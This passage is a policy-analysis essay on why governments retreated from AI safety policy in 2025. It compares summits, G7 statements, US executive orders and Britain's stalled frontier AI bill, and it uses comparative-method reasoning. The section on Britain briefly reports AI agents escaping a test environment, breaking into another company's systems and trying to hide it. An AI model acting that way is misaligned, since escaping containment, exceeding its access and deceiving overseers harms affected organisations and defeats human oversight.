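# Party Politics or Shared Pressures? Comparing Governments to Explain the 2025 Retreat from AI Safety

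## What was the 2025 retreat from AI safety?

The 2025 retreat from AI safety was a change in how many governments approached advanced artificial intelligence. In 2023 and 2024, the United States, Britain, the European Union and their allies treated the technology largely as a danger to study and contain. During 2025 they began to present it mainly as a source of growth and national strength, and several dropped, delayed or undid measures they had only recently begun. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) is an early inventory of these changes. "Retreat" fairly describes most of them, though some safety work continued much as before.

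AI safety policy is government action to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially the most capable ones. Governments can test models, require companies to report what they are building, make companies liable for damage, or limit what anyone may build or sell. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it by late 2026.

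An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks. Britain's grew out of a taskforce that received £100 million from the government in 2023. The United States announced its own institute that November, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). Japan, Canada and South Korea later said they would set up theirs.

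### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The change is easiest to follow through a series of international summits, which began, according to TIME, as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warned that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories thought the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also about "issues of control", where systems do not act as people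 intend. They agreed that frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility to test their systems, and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop domestic policies to match. They also endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so growth was a theme from the start, though a minor one.

Six months later, in Seoul, ten governments and the EU agreed on a shorter text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", and most of the rest of the text concerns all three. Yet practical support for safety was still growing. They backed creating and expanding safety institutes, and they took note of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by leading AI companies. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul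 Summit* (2024), they also agreed to link the institutes in an international network.

At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, attention had moved "almost exclusively" to competition, according to *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), an analysis by DFRLab, a research lab that studies digital policy. The hosts announced large investments, and US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The final statement still covered safety, along with inclusion and sustainability, but the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

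By the time India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the event was open to 300,000 people and was "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The summit's declaration (2026) does not contain the word "safety" or "risk", a contrast with Bletchley that CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, also drew. It comes closest in a short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the signatories noted "potential security aspects" and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The rest covers access to computing, skills, energy, science and adoption. This time the United States signed. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, saw this as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

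Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the summit declarations dropped their description of the danger and the promise to study it together, but no government gave up a legal duty by signing the later ones. The governments in New Delhi made no specific commitment to enforceable safety standards, but the earlier summits had not been set up to produce binding ones either, as DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) pointed out.

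The signatories had changed too. India's list has 87 countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, and a text that all of these and the United States can accept is likely to have little substance. Brookings also connects the new emphasis with much of the world's fear of being shut out of the technology. Signing the Delhi text was not a retreat for a country that had never had an AI safety policy.

### The same seven governments, two years apart

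The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, allows a cleaner comparison because its membership did not change. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, its members began the Hiroshima AI Process and produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The code included advice to test models for biological threats and the ability to replicate themselves.

In June 2025, under Canada's presidency, the leaders of the G7 (2025) issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. It never uses the word "safety", and "safe" appears only once, in the title of a 2024 plan on AI at work. The leaders committed to speeding up the use of AI in public services, helping small firms adopt it and meeting its demand for energy. They acknowledged some harms, chiefly the strain on energy grids and the danger that poorer countries would suffer "disruption and exclusion", but did not mention biological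 weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An annex retains the Hiroshima process for a new purpose. The leaders wanted to draw on it for tools that would help small firms deploy AI in a way that "fosters consumer trust and unlocks market opportunities".

Kraus examined the G7's earlier documents and found that the caution of 2023 was itself new. From 2016 to 2018 the members wrote about AI with enthusiasm, and alarm came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He describes the whole path as "a full circle". On that view, the alarm of 2023 needs explaining as much as its fading does. But the 2025 statement went further than a return to the earlier position, because it has no equivalent to the leaders' 2018 promise to encourage industry to address safety, liability and potential misuse.

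### The turn in Washington

In the United States the retreat went beyond wording. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and its section 4.2, in the text from the White House, put a reporting duty on the companies building the largest models. The duty applied, as a first rule, to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the government about

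- their training plans, and how they protected the process from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. It was one of 78 actions revoked by the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), alongside orders on climate, immigration and the pandemic, and the opening justification does not mention AI. The argument about AI came three days later in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It told officials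 to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind anything that hindered the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days.

In June the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would keep testing models, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would seek voluntary agreements with developers. The department also gave it the task, odd for a safety body, of representing the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

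Observers disagreed about what the 2025 changes meant. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published the opposite reading, that the institute's "core mission" continued under a new name.

The July 2025 action plan combines deregulation with safety measures. Its introduction, on the White House page *America's AI Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance". The full text, listed as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, opens its first part by attacking "red tape" and proposing to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. But the plan also asks CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and it backs research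 into interpretability (how models work inside) and methods of controlling models. On biosecurity, it would require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and would enforce this requirement rather than rely on voluntary attestation.

Some of the confusion comes from different definitions of "AI safety." Kraus notes that some Republicans hear the term as a cover for left-wing social policy, and the plan calls for deleting misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guide to AI risk. Anyone who counts those subjects as safety will see a major retreat. The retreat looks smaller if safety means preventing serious harm from capable systems, because the administration removed the reporting requirement but kept much of the testing. Policy kept changing, and in 2026 Trump signed an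 order on advanced AI with some tasks similar to those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Five signs of a retreat

Since a government can change one thing and leave another alone, it helps to look for five separate signs.

1. Official language: governments stop talking about danger and talk about opportunity, as the G7 leaders did in June 2025.
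2. The task of the safety institute: a government gives its institute other work, as the United States did when it asked CAISI to resist foreign regulation.
3. Bills dropped or delayed: in the first half of 2025 the European Commission withdrew its AI Liability Directive, a proposed law on compensation for people whom AI systems had harmed.
4. Existing law loosened: Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended the basis for the reporting duty. (This was an executive order and not a statute, which is why one signature was enough.)
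5. New law passed: Japan's parliament adopted a law in 2025 to promote the development and use of AI. This sign can point either way, because a new law with strict duties for frontier developers would be evidence against a retreat.

The signs of retreat diverge because some changes are harder to make than others. A minister can change the official language in one speech, and delaying a bill requires no action. Loosening a statute requires a majority in a legislature. An institute has staff, equipment and working relations with companies, and its researchers can continue the same tests under a new name.

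Governments' language did not always match their actions. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) records that Canada and Britain agreed on a partnership between their safety institutes at the same summit where their leaders signed a statement without the word "safety". The reverse happened in Paris, where the statement kept its passages on safety even as President Emmanuel Macron told the audience that Europe would "simplify" its rules. Language is the first sign to change and the weakest evidence. Changes in law deserve more weight because they alter what a company has to do.

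### What did not retreat

Much safety work continued through 2025. Several institutes tested models together, and the American centre kept convening their international network after it was renamed. Standards bodies continued to draft guidance on red-team testing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began collecting companies' reports on how they follow the Hiroshima code. American states passed new AI laws, including 18 in California by Kraus's count.

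The International AI Safety Report also continued. In it, an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by the British government reviews the science on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings. A new edition came out shortly before the Delhi summit, and Bengio presented it there, although the summit's declaration avoids the word "safety".

Kraus regards such cases as increasingly the exception. That seems right for diplomacy and new obligations, but less so for research. Apart from the state laws, most of what survived is work to understand risk, which requires nothing from companies beyond what they have agreed to provide. Governments kept studying the risks in 2025 but lost interest in discussing or regulating them.

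### The puzzle

The change from Democrats to Republicans could explain the retreat in Washington, but party change is a weaker explanation elsewhere. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) traced the turn through the United States, Britain, France, the EU and the G7 in the first six months of 2025. In Britain, the Conservatives had convened the Bletchley summit and founded the institute, and a Labour government then declined to sign the Paris statement and replaced "safety" with "security" in the institute's name. In France, Japan and Canada, no new party had come to power. Macron was president throughout, Japan's conservatives led both the government that started the Hiroshima process and the one that passed the 2025 law, and Canada's Liberals governed both when the country signed at Bletchley and when it hosted the G7 in 2025. Governments of the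 left, right and centre moved in the same direction within about a year, and most had no election of their own that could explain the shift, though the American election might.

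## What could a comparison of governments show about its causes?

The governments' parallel turn seems to count against blaming the retreat on party politics. The strength of this evidence depends on what each rival explanation predicts and whether the governments decided independently. Writers on the retreat have proposed four explanations, and several writers combine more than one.

### Four explanations and who holds them

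On the domestic partisan explanation, the retreat happened because Republicans replaced Democrats in Washington. CEPA's *US AI Action Plan Prioritizes Innovation* reads the American case roughly this way: Biden wanted guardrails around an unpredictable technology, and Trump's plan was a "sharp reversal". Congress had passed no major AI law, so each president could set a new direction by executive order, as CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) points out. (CERRE is a European think tank, and Amazon and Microsoft supported the project.)

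Others see more continuity. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision‐Making*, argue that Biden also relied largely on voluntary guidance, and that American governments have long been reluctant to impose binding rules on new technologies. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* dates the first signs of the retreat to Biden's last months, when his national security adviser presented the government as helping frontier companies in the contest with China. By then, eight Democratic members of Congress had opposed a California bill on frontier models, out of concern for the state's "innovation economy". A Democratic president might well have loosened policy in 2025 too, though it is hard to imagine one revoking Biden's order on the first day.

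The left-right explanation is the wider claim that, in any country, right-wing governments retreat from AI safety policy and left-wing ones do not. Hardly anyone defends it in this pure form. The AI Now Institute comes closest, listing "rightward electoral shifts" among the causes of Europe's drift toward deregulation, along with Trump and the growing treatment of AI as a security matter.

Under the American influence explanation, other governments retreated from AI safety because the new US administration pressed, threatened or inspired them. Kraus puts this explanation first in his account and calls it "the Trump effect". Foreign leaders who wanted to calm relations with the US administration had a reason not to push AI policies it disliked. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* raises the same possibility about European calls to pause the EU's AI Act.

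Two weeks after the Paris summit, Mügge and Saari (2025) asked in *The EU AI Policy Pivot* whether Brussels had capitulated to Trump or adapted to a new situation. European officials might intend looser rules to help European firms, as part of an effort to depend less on the United States, even if the rules look like a gift to American companies. In that case, American threats would have caused the retreat even though European officials had not given in to them.

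The structural explanation attributes the retreat to pressures that governments of all parties share: growth, international competition and the power of industry. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* describes the EU and the United States as competing for the same investment while large technology companies lobby both. CERRE calls "middle powers" such as Britain, Canada and Japan "structurally constrained" because most of the companies that matter are foreign.

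Some writers who describe these pressures doubt that they justify the policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises officials and firms for using national security to promote the belief that every month gained is worth more than any reduction in risk from oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that advocates of deregulation in the EU present it as a boost to competitiveness, when Europe's real obstacles are thin funding, divided markets and reliance on foreign infrastructure. But a government can act on a mistaken belief about competition, so these criticisms do not count against the structural explanation of what caused the retreat.

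### What the published comparisons have done

Few writers have compared governments to choose between these explanations. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone mentions changes in government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition in a single sentence, then discusses how advocates should respond.

Kraus goes further by using timing. He argues that Trump cannot be the whole explanation, since France was already opposing rules for general-purpose AI in late 2023. He then looks for "deeper reasons", including France's hopes for its own AI company Mistral, the industry's growing revenue, and military uses of AI. His article shows that something besides Trump influenced at least one country, but it doesn't try to measure how large that influence was.

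The widest comparison is by Mark and Morison, who read policy papers, draft rules and government statements from the United States, the EU and China, dating from 2020 to early 2025. American policy treats the problem of AI as an "innovation gap", European policy as a "trust deficit" and Chinese policy as a "stability risk". Yet in all three they found "regulatory softening", with governments giving innovation more weight relative to precaution.

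China is a useful case because one party has ruled throughout, so no election can explain a change. Its softening also began early. The final version of its 2023 rules on generative AI was noticeably lighter than the draft, after industry objected. But Mark and Morison's article is about automated decisions in government, such as in courts and welfare offices, not frontier AI. They also chose documents for their prominence. The causes they list are renewed optimism, economic competition, national security "and/or" ambitions for global leadership, and they do not test one against another.

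### What each explanation predicts

A test needs cases where the explanations disagree. The table sets out what each would lead one to expect, taken alone.

| Explanation | Left government abroad | Right government abroad | Democratic US state | Republican US state | Government that changes policy without changing party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic partisan | No turn, unless another cause produces one | No turn, unless another cause produces one | Keeps or adds safety laws, if state parties follow national ones | Avoids or loosens them, on the same condition | Should not occur in Washington |
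| Left-right | Holds firm | Retreats | Keeps or adds safety laws | Avoids or loosens them | Rare |
| American influence | Turns after Trump's election, soonest where it depends most on the United States | The same, perhaps more willingly | No clear prediction; federal threats may deter it | No clear prediction; loyalty to Trump may deter it | Common abroad from 2025 |
| Structural | Turns when investment or competition presses | The same | Retreats where the industry is strong | The same | Common, and possible before 2025 |

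A retreat by a left-wing government counts against the left-right explanation, but it fits both American influence and structural pressure. Telling those two apart requires comparing when governments retreated or how exposed they were to American pressure. A retreat that began before Trump's election, or by a government that had little to fear from American tariffs, favours the structural explanation.

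American states allow a different comparison, between Democratic and Republican states that share a president, a national economy and much of their news. Those shared conditions are less likely to explain differences between the two groups. But California is both heavily Democratic and home to much of the AI industry. Party and industry can push lawmakers there in opposite directions, and a moderate law could result from both.

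The United States is also a case for the last column. CERRE distinguishes Trump's first six months, when the administration relied on competition between companies, from the July 2025 plan, which gave the federal government a role across the whole industry. The same party was in power in both periods.

### Why parties might differ, and why they might not

The left-right explanation has a respected precedent in partisan theory, which the political scientist Douglas Hibbs set out in his 1977 article *Political Parties and Macroeconomic Policy*. Hibbs found that in post-war Western Europe and North America, unemployment tended to be lower and inflation higher where left parties governed more often. He argued that parties look after their core supporters, and that unemployment hurts wage earners most, while people with financial assets have more to fear from inflation.

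This reasoning extends naturally but imperfectly to AI. Left-wing governments might be more willing to restrain companies on behalf of workers. If so, the party in power would be a good guide to policy on automated hiring or job losses, but a poorer guide to policy on engineered pathogens, which would kill supporters of every party.

Partisan theory also concerns average differences between parties, so one left-wing government that retreats does not refute it. If left-wing and right-wing governments retreat in parallel, that is evidence against party as the cause of the change, but much weaker evidence about whether parties differ at any given time. A left-wing government could drop half of a strict plan while a right-wing government dropped half of a mild one, and the left-wing government would still have the stricter policy.

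The structural explanation draws on Charles Lindblom's argument in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that elected officials need jobs and growth to stay in office, but private companies decide whether to invest. If a policy threatens profits, companies invest less, people lose work and voters blame the government. Officials who foresee this drop the policy. Companies don't have to conspire or even lobby for this to happen, and a socialist minister faces the same penalty as a conservative one.

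Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein examined this argument with formal models in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988) and found it weaker than it looks for a policy already in force. A government can redistribute a good deal of income without discouraging investment by taxing the profits that shareholders consume and sparing those that firms reinvest. But shareholders who expect such a tax have a reason to take their profits out before it begins, so investment falls in the meantime.

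If something similar holds for AI, a government with a bill pending should feel more pressure than one with a settled law. The analogy is loose because safety duties raise the cost of making a product rather than taxing its consumption. Still, it is a reason to look closely at governments that had announced rules but not yet applied them.

Governments also depended on private investment in 2023, when they were founding safety institutes, so Lindblom's argument can by itself explain the 2025 retreat only if that pressure grew. Figures that Mark and Morison collected suggest it did. Private investment in AI fell by 26 per cent worldwide from 2021 to 2022, then reached a record of more than $252 billion in 2024. The share of surveyed organisations using AI rose from 55 to 78 per cent in a year. Governments would therefore have had more to lose from strict rules in 2025 than in 2023. But this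 shows only that AI investment and use rose as governments retreated from safety, and the shock of ChatGPT explains the alarm of 2023 at least as well as a dip in investment does.

### Mill's methods, and Mill's own doubts about them

Political scientists call the systematic analysis of a small number of cases "the comparative method" (Collier, *The Comparative Method*). Much of its logic comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who in 1843 described several ways to find a cause by elimination.

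In his method of agreement, one takes cases that share an outcome and looks for the only other thing they have in common. Labour Britain, centrist France, conservative Japan and Liberal Canada all turned. Their parties differ, so party drops out as the common cause. A later version is the "most different systems" design of Przeworski and Henry Teune, in which a researcher deliberately picks countries that are unlike one another, so that whatever still holds across them is unlikely to depend on national peculiarities. (This is the usual pairing; Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, matches the design with Mill's other main method instead.)

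These countries all faced competition and wanted growth, but in 2025 they were also all dealing with Donald Trump. The method of agreement therefore cannot show whether structural pressure or American influence caused their retreat from AI safety.

The method of difference compares two cases that are alike in every respect except one, where the outcome occurs in only one of them. The United States on 19 and 21 January 2025 comes unusually close to this. The companies, models and rivals were the same on both days, but by the 21st the country had a different president and the reporting duty had lost its legal basis. The change of party clearly caused that loss. The comparison gets weaker as the interval grows, because other events in the six months before the July action plan could have contributed to it.

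The method works less well between countries. In *A System of Logic*, Mill argued that two nations could not be identical in everything except their policy on tariffs, because identical nations would have chosen the same policy. Whatever made them choose differently, he added, might also have made one of them richer. Likewise, if one government kept strict AI rules while a similar neighbour dropped them, whatever made them choose differently may matter more than their parties.

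Mill had a further objection that applies directly to the parallel turn. The same effect can have different causes in different places, which he called the plurality of causes. Faulty wiring can burn one house even if lightning burned the one next door. Finding an effect without a supposed cause shows that the cause is not always needed, Mill wrote, but "not that, when present, it does not contribute its share".

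The turns in France, Japan and Canada show that a government can retreat without changing party. The change of party may still have been important in the United States, and the other countries might not have turned without it, because the election could have affected them through American influence. Only turns that began before Trump won can show that his victory was not necessary for every retreat, so the French reversal of 2023 matters more than its modest size suggests.

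In *Small N's and big conclusions*, Lieberson lists the assumptions a researcher must make to use Mill's methods on a handful of cases: the cause always produces its effect, the researcher measures everything correctly, there is only one cause, and causes do not interact. Hardly any political event meets all four conditions. It seems better to ask which explanation makes the observed cases more probable, and by how much.

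### Five decisions or one?

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of customs in many societies, treating each society as a separate piece of evidence. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had copied a custom or inherited it from a common source. Two societies that got a custom from the same neighbour are closer to one observation than to two. Researchers call this Galton's problem, and it applies directly to governments that meet at summits and sign the same statements.

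An illustrative example, with made-up numbers, shows how much is at stake. Suppose the structural explanation gives each of five governments a 0.7 chance of turning, while a rival explanation, on which each turns only for its own domestic reasons, gives each a 0.2 chance. All five turn. If they decided independently, the evidence favours the structural explanation by

(0.7 / 0.2)^5 = 3.5^5 ≈ 525 to 1.

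Now suppose that all five governments responded to one common influence, so that either all would turn or none would, with the same chances of 0.7 and 0.2. There is then one event to explain, and the evidence favours the structural explanation by only 3.5 to 1. If the five governments amount to two independent decisions, the ratio is about 12 to 1.

These ratios measure how far the evidence should move an earlier opinion, so the final opinion also depends on the starting one. Someone who began by thinking the rival explanation ten times as likely would end at about 52 to 1 in favour of the structural explanation after five independent turns. If the turns all came from one common push, the same person should still prefer the rival by nearly 3 to 1.

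A common push could also come from outside the United States. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and alarmed investors around the world. Five governments that panicked about DeepSeek would also be closer to one observation than five, even though competition is a structural pressure. Galton's problem therefore makes the parallel between governments weaker evidence without favoring either explanation.

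Most real cases will fall between the extremes. France helps to make EU law, so its position is clearly connected to the European Commission's, while Japan's parliament could act more independently. If common pressure from Washington caused the retreat, governments that depend heavily on Washington should have moved sooner or further than others, and none should have moved before the pressure began.

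### The governments that did not turn

The five governments in the example have another weakness if someone chose them because they turned. Every government on the list would then have turned whichever explanation is true, so their turning favours neither, and the ratio is 1 to 1 instead of 525 to 1.

A dispute about revolutions illustrates the danger. The sociologist Theda Skocpol studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that foreign threats helped cause them. Barbara Geddes objected that many countries face foreign threats without having a revolution. In nine Latin American countries, she found eight serious military defeats, only one of which was followed by a revolution within twenty years. She also found two revolutions without a recent defeat.

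This ruled out any simple law, but Sekhon noticed that the same cases could support a weaker version of Skocpol's idea. Revolution followed one defeat in eight. On a cautious count, it occurred in only about one in eighteen of the twenty-year periods without a defeat. Foreign threat was neither necessary nor sufficient, yet it may have made revolution more likely. (Or weak states may attract both invasions and revolutions, as Sekhon warned, in which case the threat may have done nothing.)

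For AI policy, the equivalent is to compare how often governments retreated under strong pressure and under weak pressure. The comparison has to include governments that kept or strengthened their safety policies. California and New York, for instance, passed laws on frontier models after the federal retreat had begun, and California did so even though much of the industry is based there.

Adding such cases can change the result a great deal. In the illustrative example, each government that holds firm counts against the structural explanation, because the chance of holding firm is 0.3 under that explanation and 0.8 under its rival. Adding three such governments to five independent turns would reduce the ratio favoring the structural explanation from 525:1 to about 28:1, and adding five would reduce it to about 4:1. One safeguard is to choose the governments before looking at what they did,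 for instance by taking all seven members of the G7.

### Several sufficient causes

A retreat may also have several causes when fewer would have been enough. The EU postponed the duties it had set for high-risk AI systems, which are those used where errors can seriously harm people, such as in hiring or credit. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and American officials and large technology companies were pressing for looser rules. Perugini concludes in *Europe's regulatory double bind* that public sources alone cannot settle how much weight each cause deserves.

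If American pressure and late standards could each have caused the delay alone, it would still have happened without one of them, because the other would have been enough. This could be misread as showing that neither cause mattered. Narrower questions are often more useful, such as why a delay came when it did, how long it was, and which duties it covered. Late standards might explain a short postponement, but they would not explain the permanent deletion of a rule well.

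Causes can also work together or against each other. Weak growth might make a government willing to loosen its rules, and an American threat might then determine when it does so. But American pressure could also slow a retreat. The AI Now Institute observed in 2025 that European policymakers were wary of reopening agreed laws, partly because giving in to Washington would look embarrassing. A single percentage for "American influence" would not capture these opposing effects.

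### Deciding what counts as a turn

All of this assumes that one can tell whether a government turned away from AI safety, which is often a matter of judgement. A bill could be withdrawn because of a change of mind or a failure to agree. When the European Commission gave up its AI Liability Directive, many commentators saw deregulation, but Mügge and Saari saw an inability to gather enough support, "a sign of dissensus, not consensus".

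The American action plan poses a similar difficulty. It attacks regulation, but CERRE warns against treating it as traditional free-market policy, given how far the federal government meant to involve itself in the industry. A government can retreat from safety duties while increasing its control over AI.

Reclassifying even one government can substantially change the result of a comparison. In the illustrative example, counting one of the five governments as not having turned reduces the ratio from 525 to 1 to about 56 to 1. The risk of bias is greatest when the person classifying a government already knows which party runs it.

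Whether party seems to matter can depend on what counts as a retreat. CEPA reported two European reactions to the AI Act in 2025 that show this. Sweden's conservative prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. Spain's Socialist digital minister, Óscar López, supported streamlining but rejected a full rollback, and said the aim was "synchronizing our clocks". If streamlining counts as a retreat, left and right moved together, but otherwise the two statements are evidence that party matters. Anyone comparing governments should decide whether streamlining counts before checking party membership.

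## Why did Britain's Labour government not pass the AI law it promised?

Britain is the hardest case for the left-right explanation, because a left-wing party there said it would regulate AI and had the votes to do so. Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised to regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models. It then won a majority of more than 170 seats in the House of Commons. In December 2026 it still had no bill on frontier AI, and its business secretary was arguing against one.

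### An institute without a law

The Conservatives had chosen to study frontier AI without regulating it. In a white paper of March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government proposed no new AI law and instead asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, to apply a shared set of principles using their existing powers. That October, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. His answer was the safety institute, whose staff would find out what the models could do.

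Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, describes the institute as the first of its kind. By late 2025 seven other countries had one, but she considers Britain's the only well-resourced one. However, the institute could not require companies to share their models, so they decided whether and when to do so.

In February 2024, Sunak's ministers wrote that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI, once it understood the risks better. The two main parties therefore disagreed more about when Britain needed a law than about whether it needed one.

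### What Labour promised

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for members of parliament, notes that the new government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws. But the wording was weaker: the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. It listed no AI bill in the programme it published that day. So Labour had already left itself room to delay by July, four months before Donald Trump won the American election.

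AI companies had voluntarily agreed to let governments test their models, and in November 2024 Peter Kyle, Keir Starmer's technology secretary, said he would make those agreements legally binding within the next year. He also wanted to make the institute independent of ministers. The law would have required companies to hand over their most powerful models for testing, but put no new duties on their everyday customers or the thousands of firms building ordinary AI products.

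### How the bill slipped in 2025

Ministers had meanwhile asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, for a plan to make Britain richer through AI. He delivered the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, a week before Trump took office, and Starmer's government took up all fifty of its recommendations. Most concerned computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Clifford supported the institute, but he called Britain's light regulation an advantage over stricter countries and urged ministers to preserve it.

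When the government declined to sign the Paris declaration in February, it said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Three days after the summit, Kyle announced the institute's new name. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

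Rachovitsa sees these decisions as Britain aligning itself with American priorities. The institute removed phrases such as "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" from its public materials, and Britain and the United States proposed a new name for the international network of safety institutes, which the other members rejected. But Britain also helped lead the network's second and third joint testing exercises, and the United States took part in neither. Her claim that the institute now studies only security risks, meaning attacks by outsiders, also seems too strong. Ministers still rely on the institute for advice about AI systems that act beyond their instructions, which is a safety problem by almost any definition.

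The promised bill was delayed at about the same time. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had hoped to publish it before Christmas but were now holding it back, partly to align with the Trump administration and partly because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would also deal with copyright, after a long dispute in parliament over whether AI companies could train their models on musicians' and writers' work without permission.

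This made the law harder to pass, because a testing duty affects a few companies, while copyright sets the whole AI industry against publishers, record labels and artists. The government had not found a settlement that satisfied both sides. Kyle moved to another post in September 2025, and the plan for compulsory testing lapsed without becoming a bill.

By October 2026, according to Rough, the government had still not introduced the kind of legislation it had promised. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it some powers to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them.

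### Alarm returns under Burnham

In the summer of 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister. He abolished the science and technology department, which had been responsible for the promised law, and moved its AI work to the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gained the right to attend cabinet.

The new government soon faced much more pressure to act. In July, AI agents from OpenAI had escaped a test environment, broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done. In a letter of 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. (She also objected that Clifford was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public research funder. His move came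 long after the Action Plan, so it says little about why he wrote what he did, but it does show how close the government's advisers and the industry had become.)

Ministers turned down the more drastic proposals, including an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous models. They argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if people elsewhere could still use or build it, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to back a bill banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government called the bill, which came from Alex Sobel, one of Burnham's own MPs, the wrong approach.

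At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan gave an unusual reason for not legislating. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, asked lawyers about this claim. John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought Narayan was overstating it, because a developer who copies protected work usually risks a civil lawsuit and does not commit a crime. Even a real ban on training in Britain would not cover a model that an American company trains at home and sells to British customers, which is the case the manifesto promise was about.

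Narayan (2026) gave a better argument on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, comparing the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little because nobody could enforce them, and appointing four inspectors began to solve that problem. He added that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not "look to law alone".

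The history supports the case for legal powers as well as expertise. Parliament created those inspectors through the Factory Act, which gave them the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical specialists, but it has no comparable right to enter AI companies.

Narayan (2026) set out the government's practical steps in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to parliament on the same day. The government was extending a programme that had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments and other public bodies. It was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. It was also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations would report near misses involving AI. That bill, already before parliament, was meant to protect services such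 as energy, health and water.

### A clause in a cyber bill

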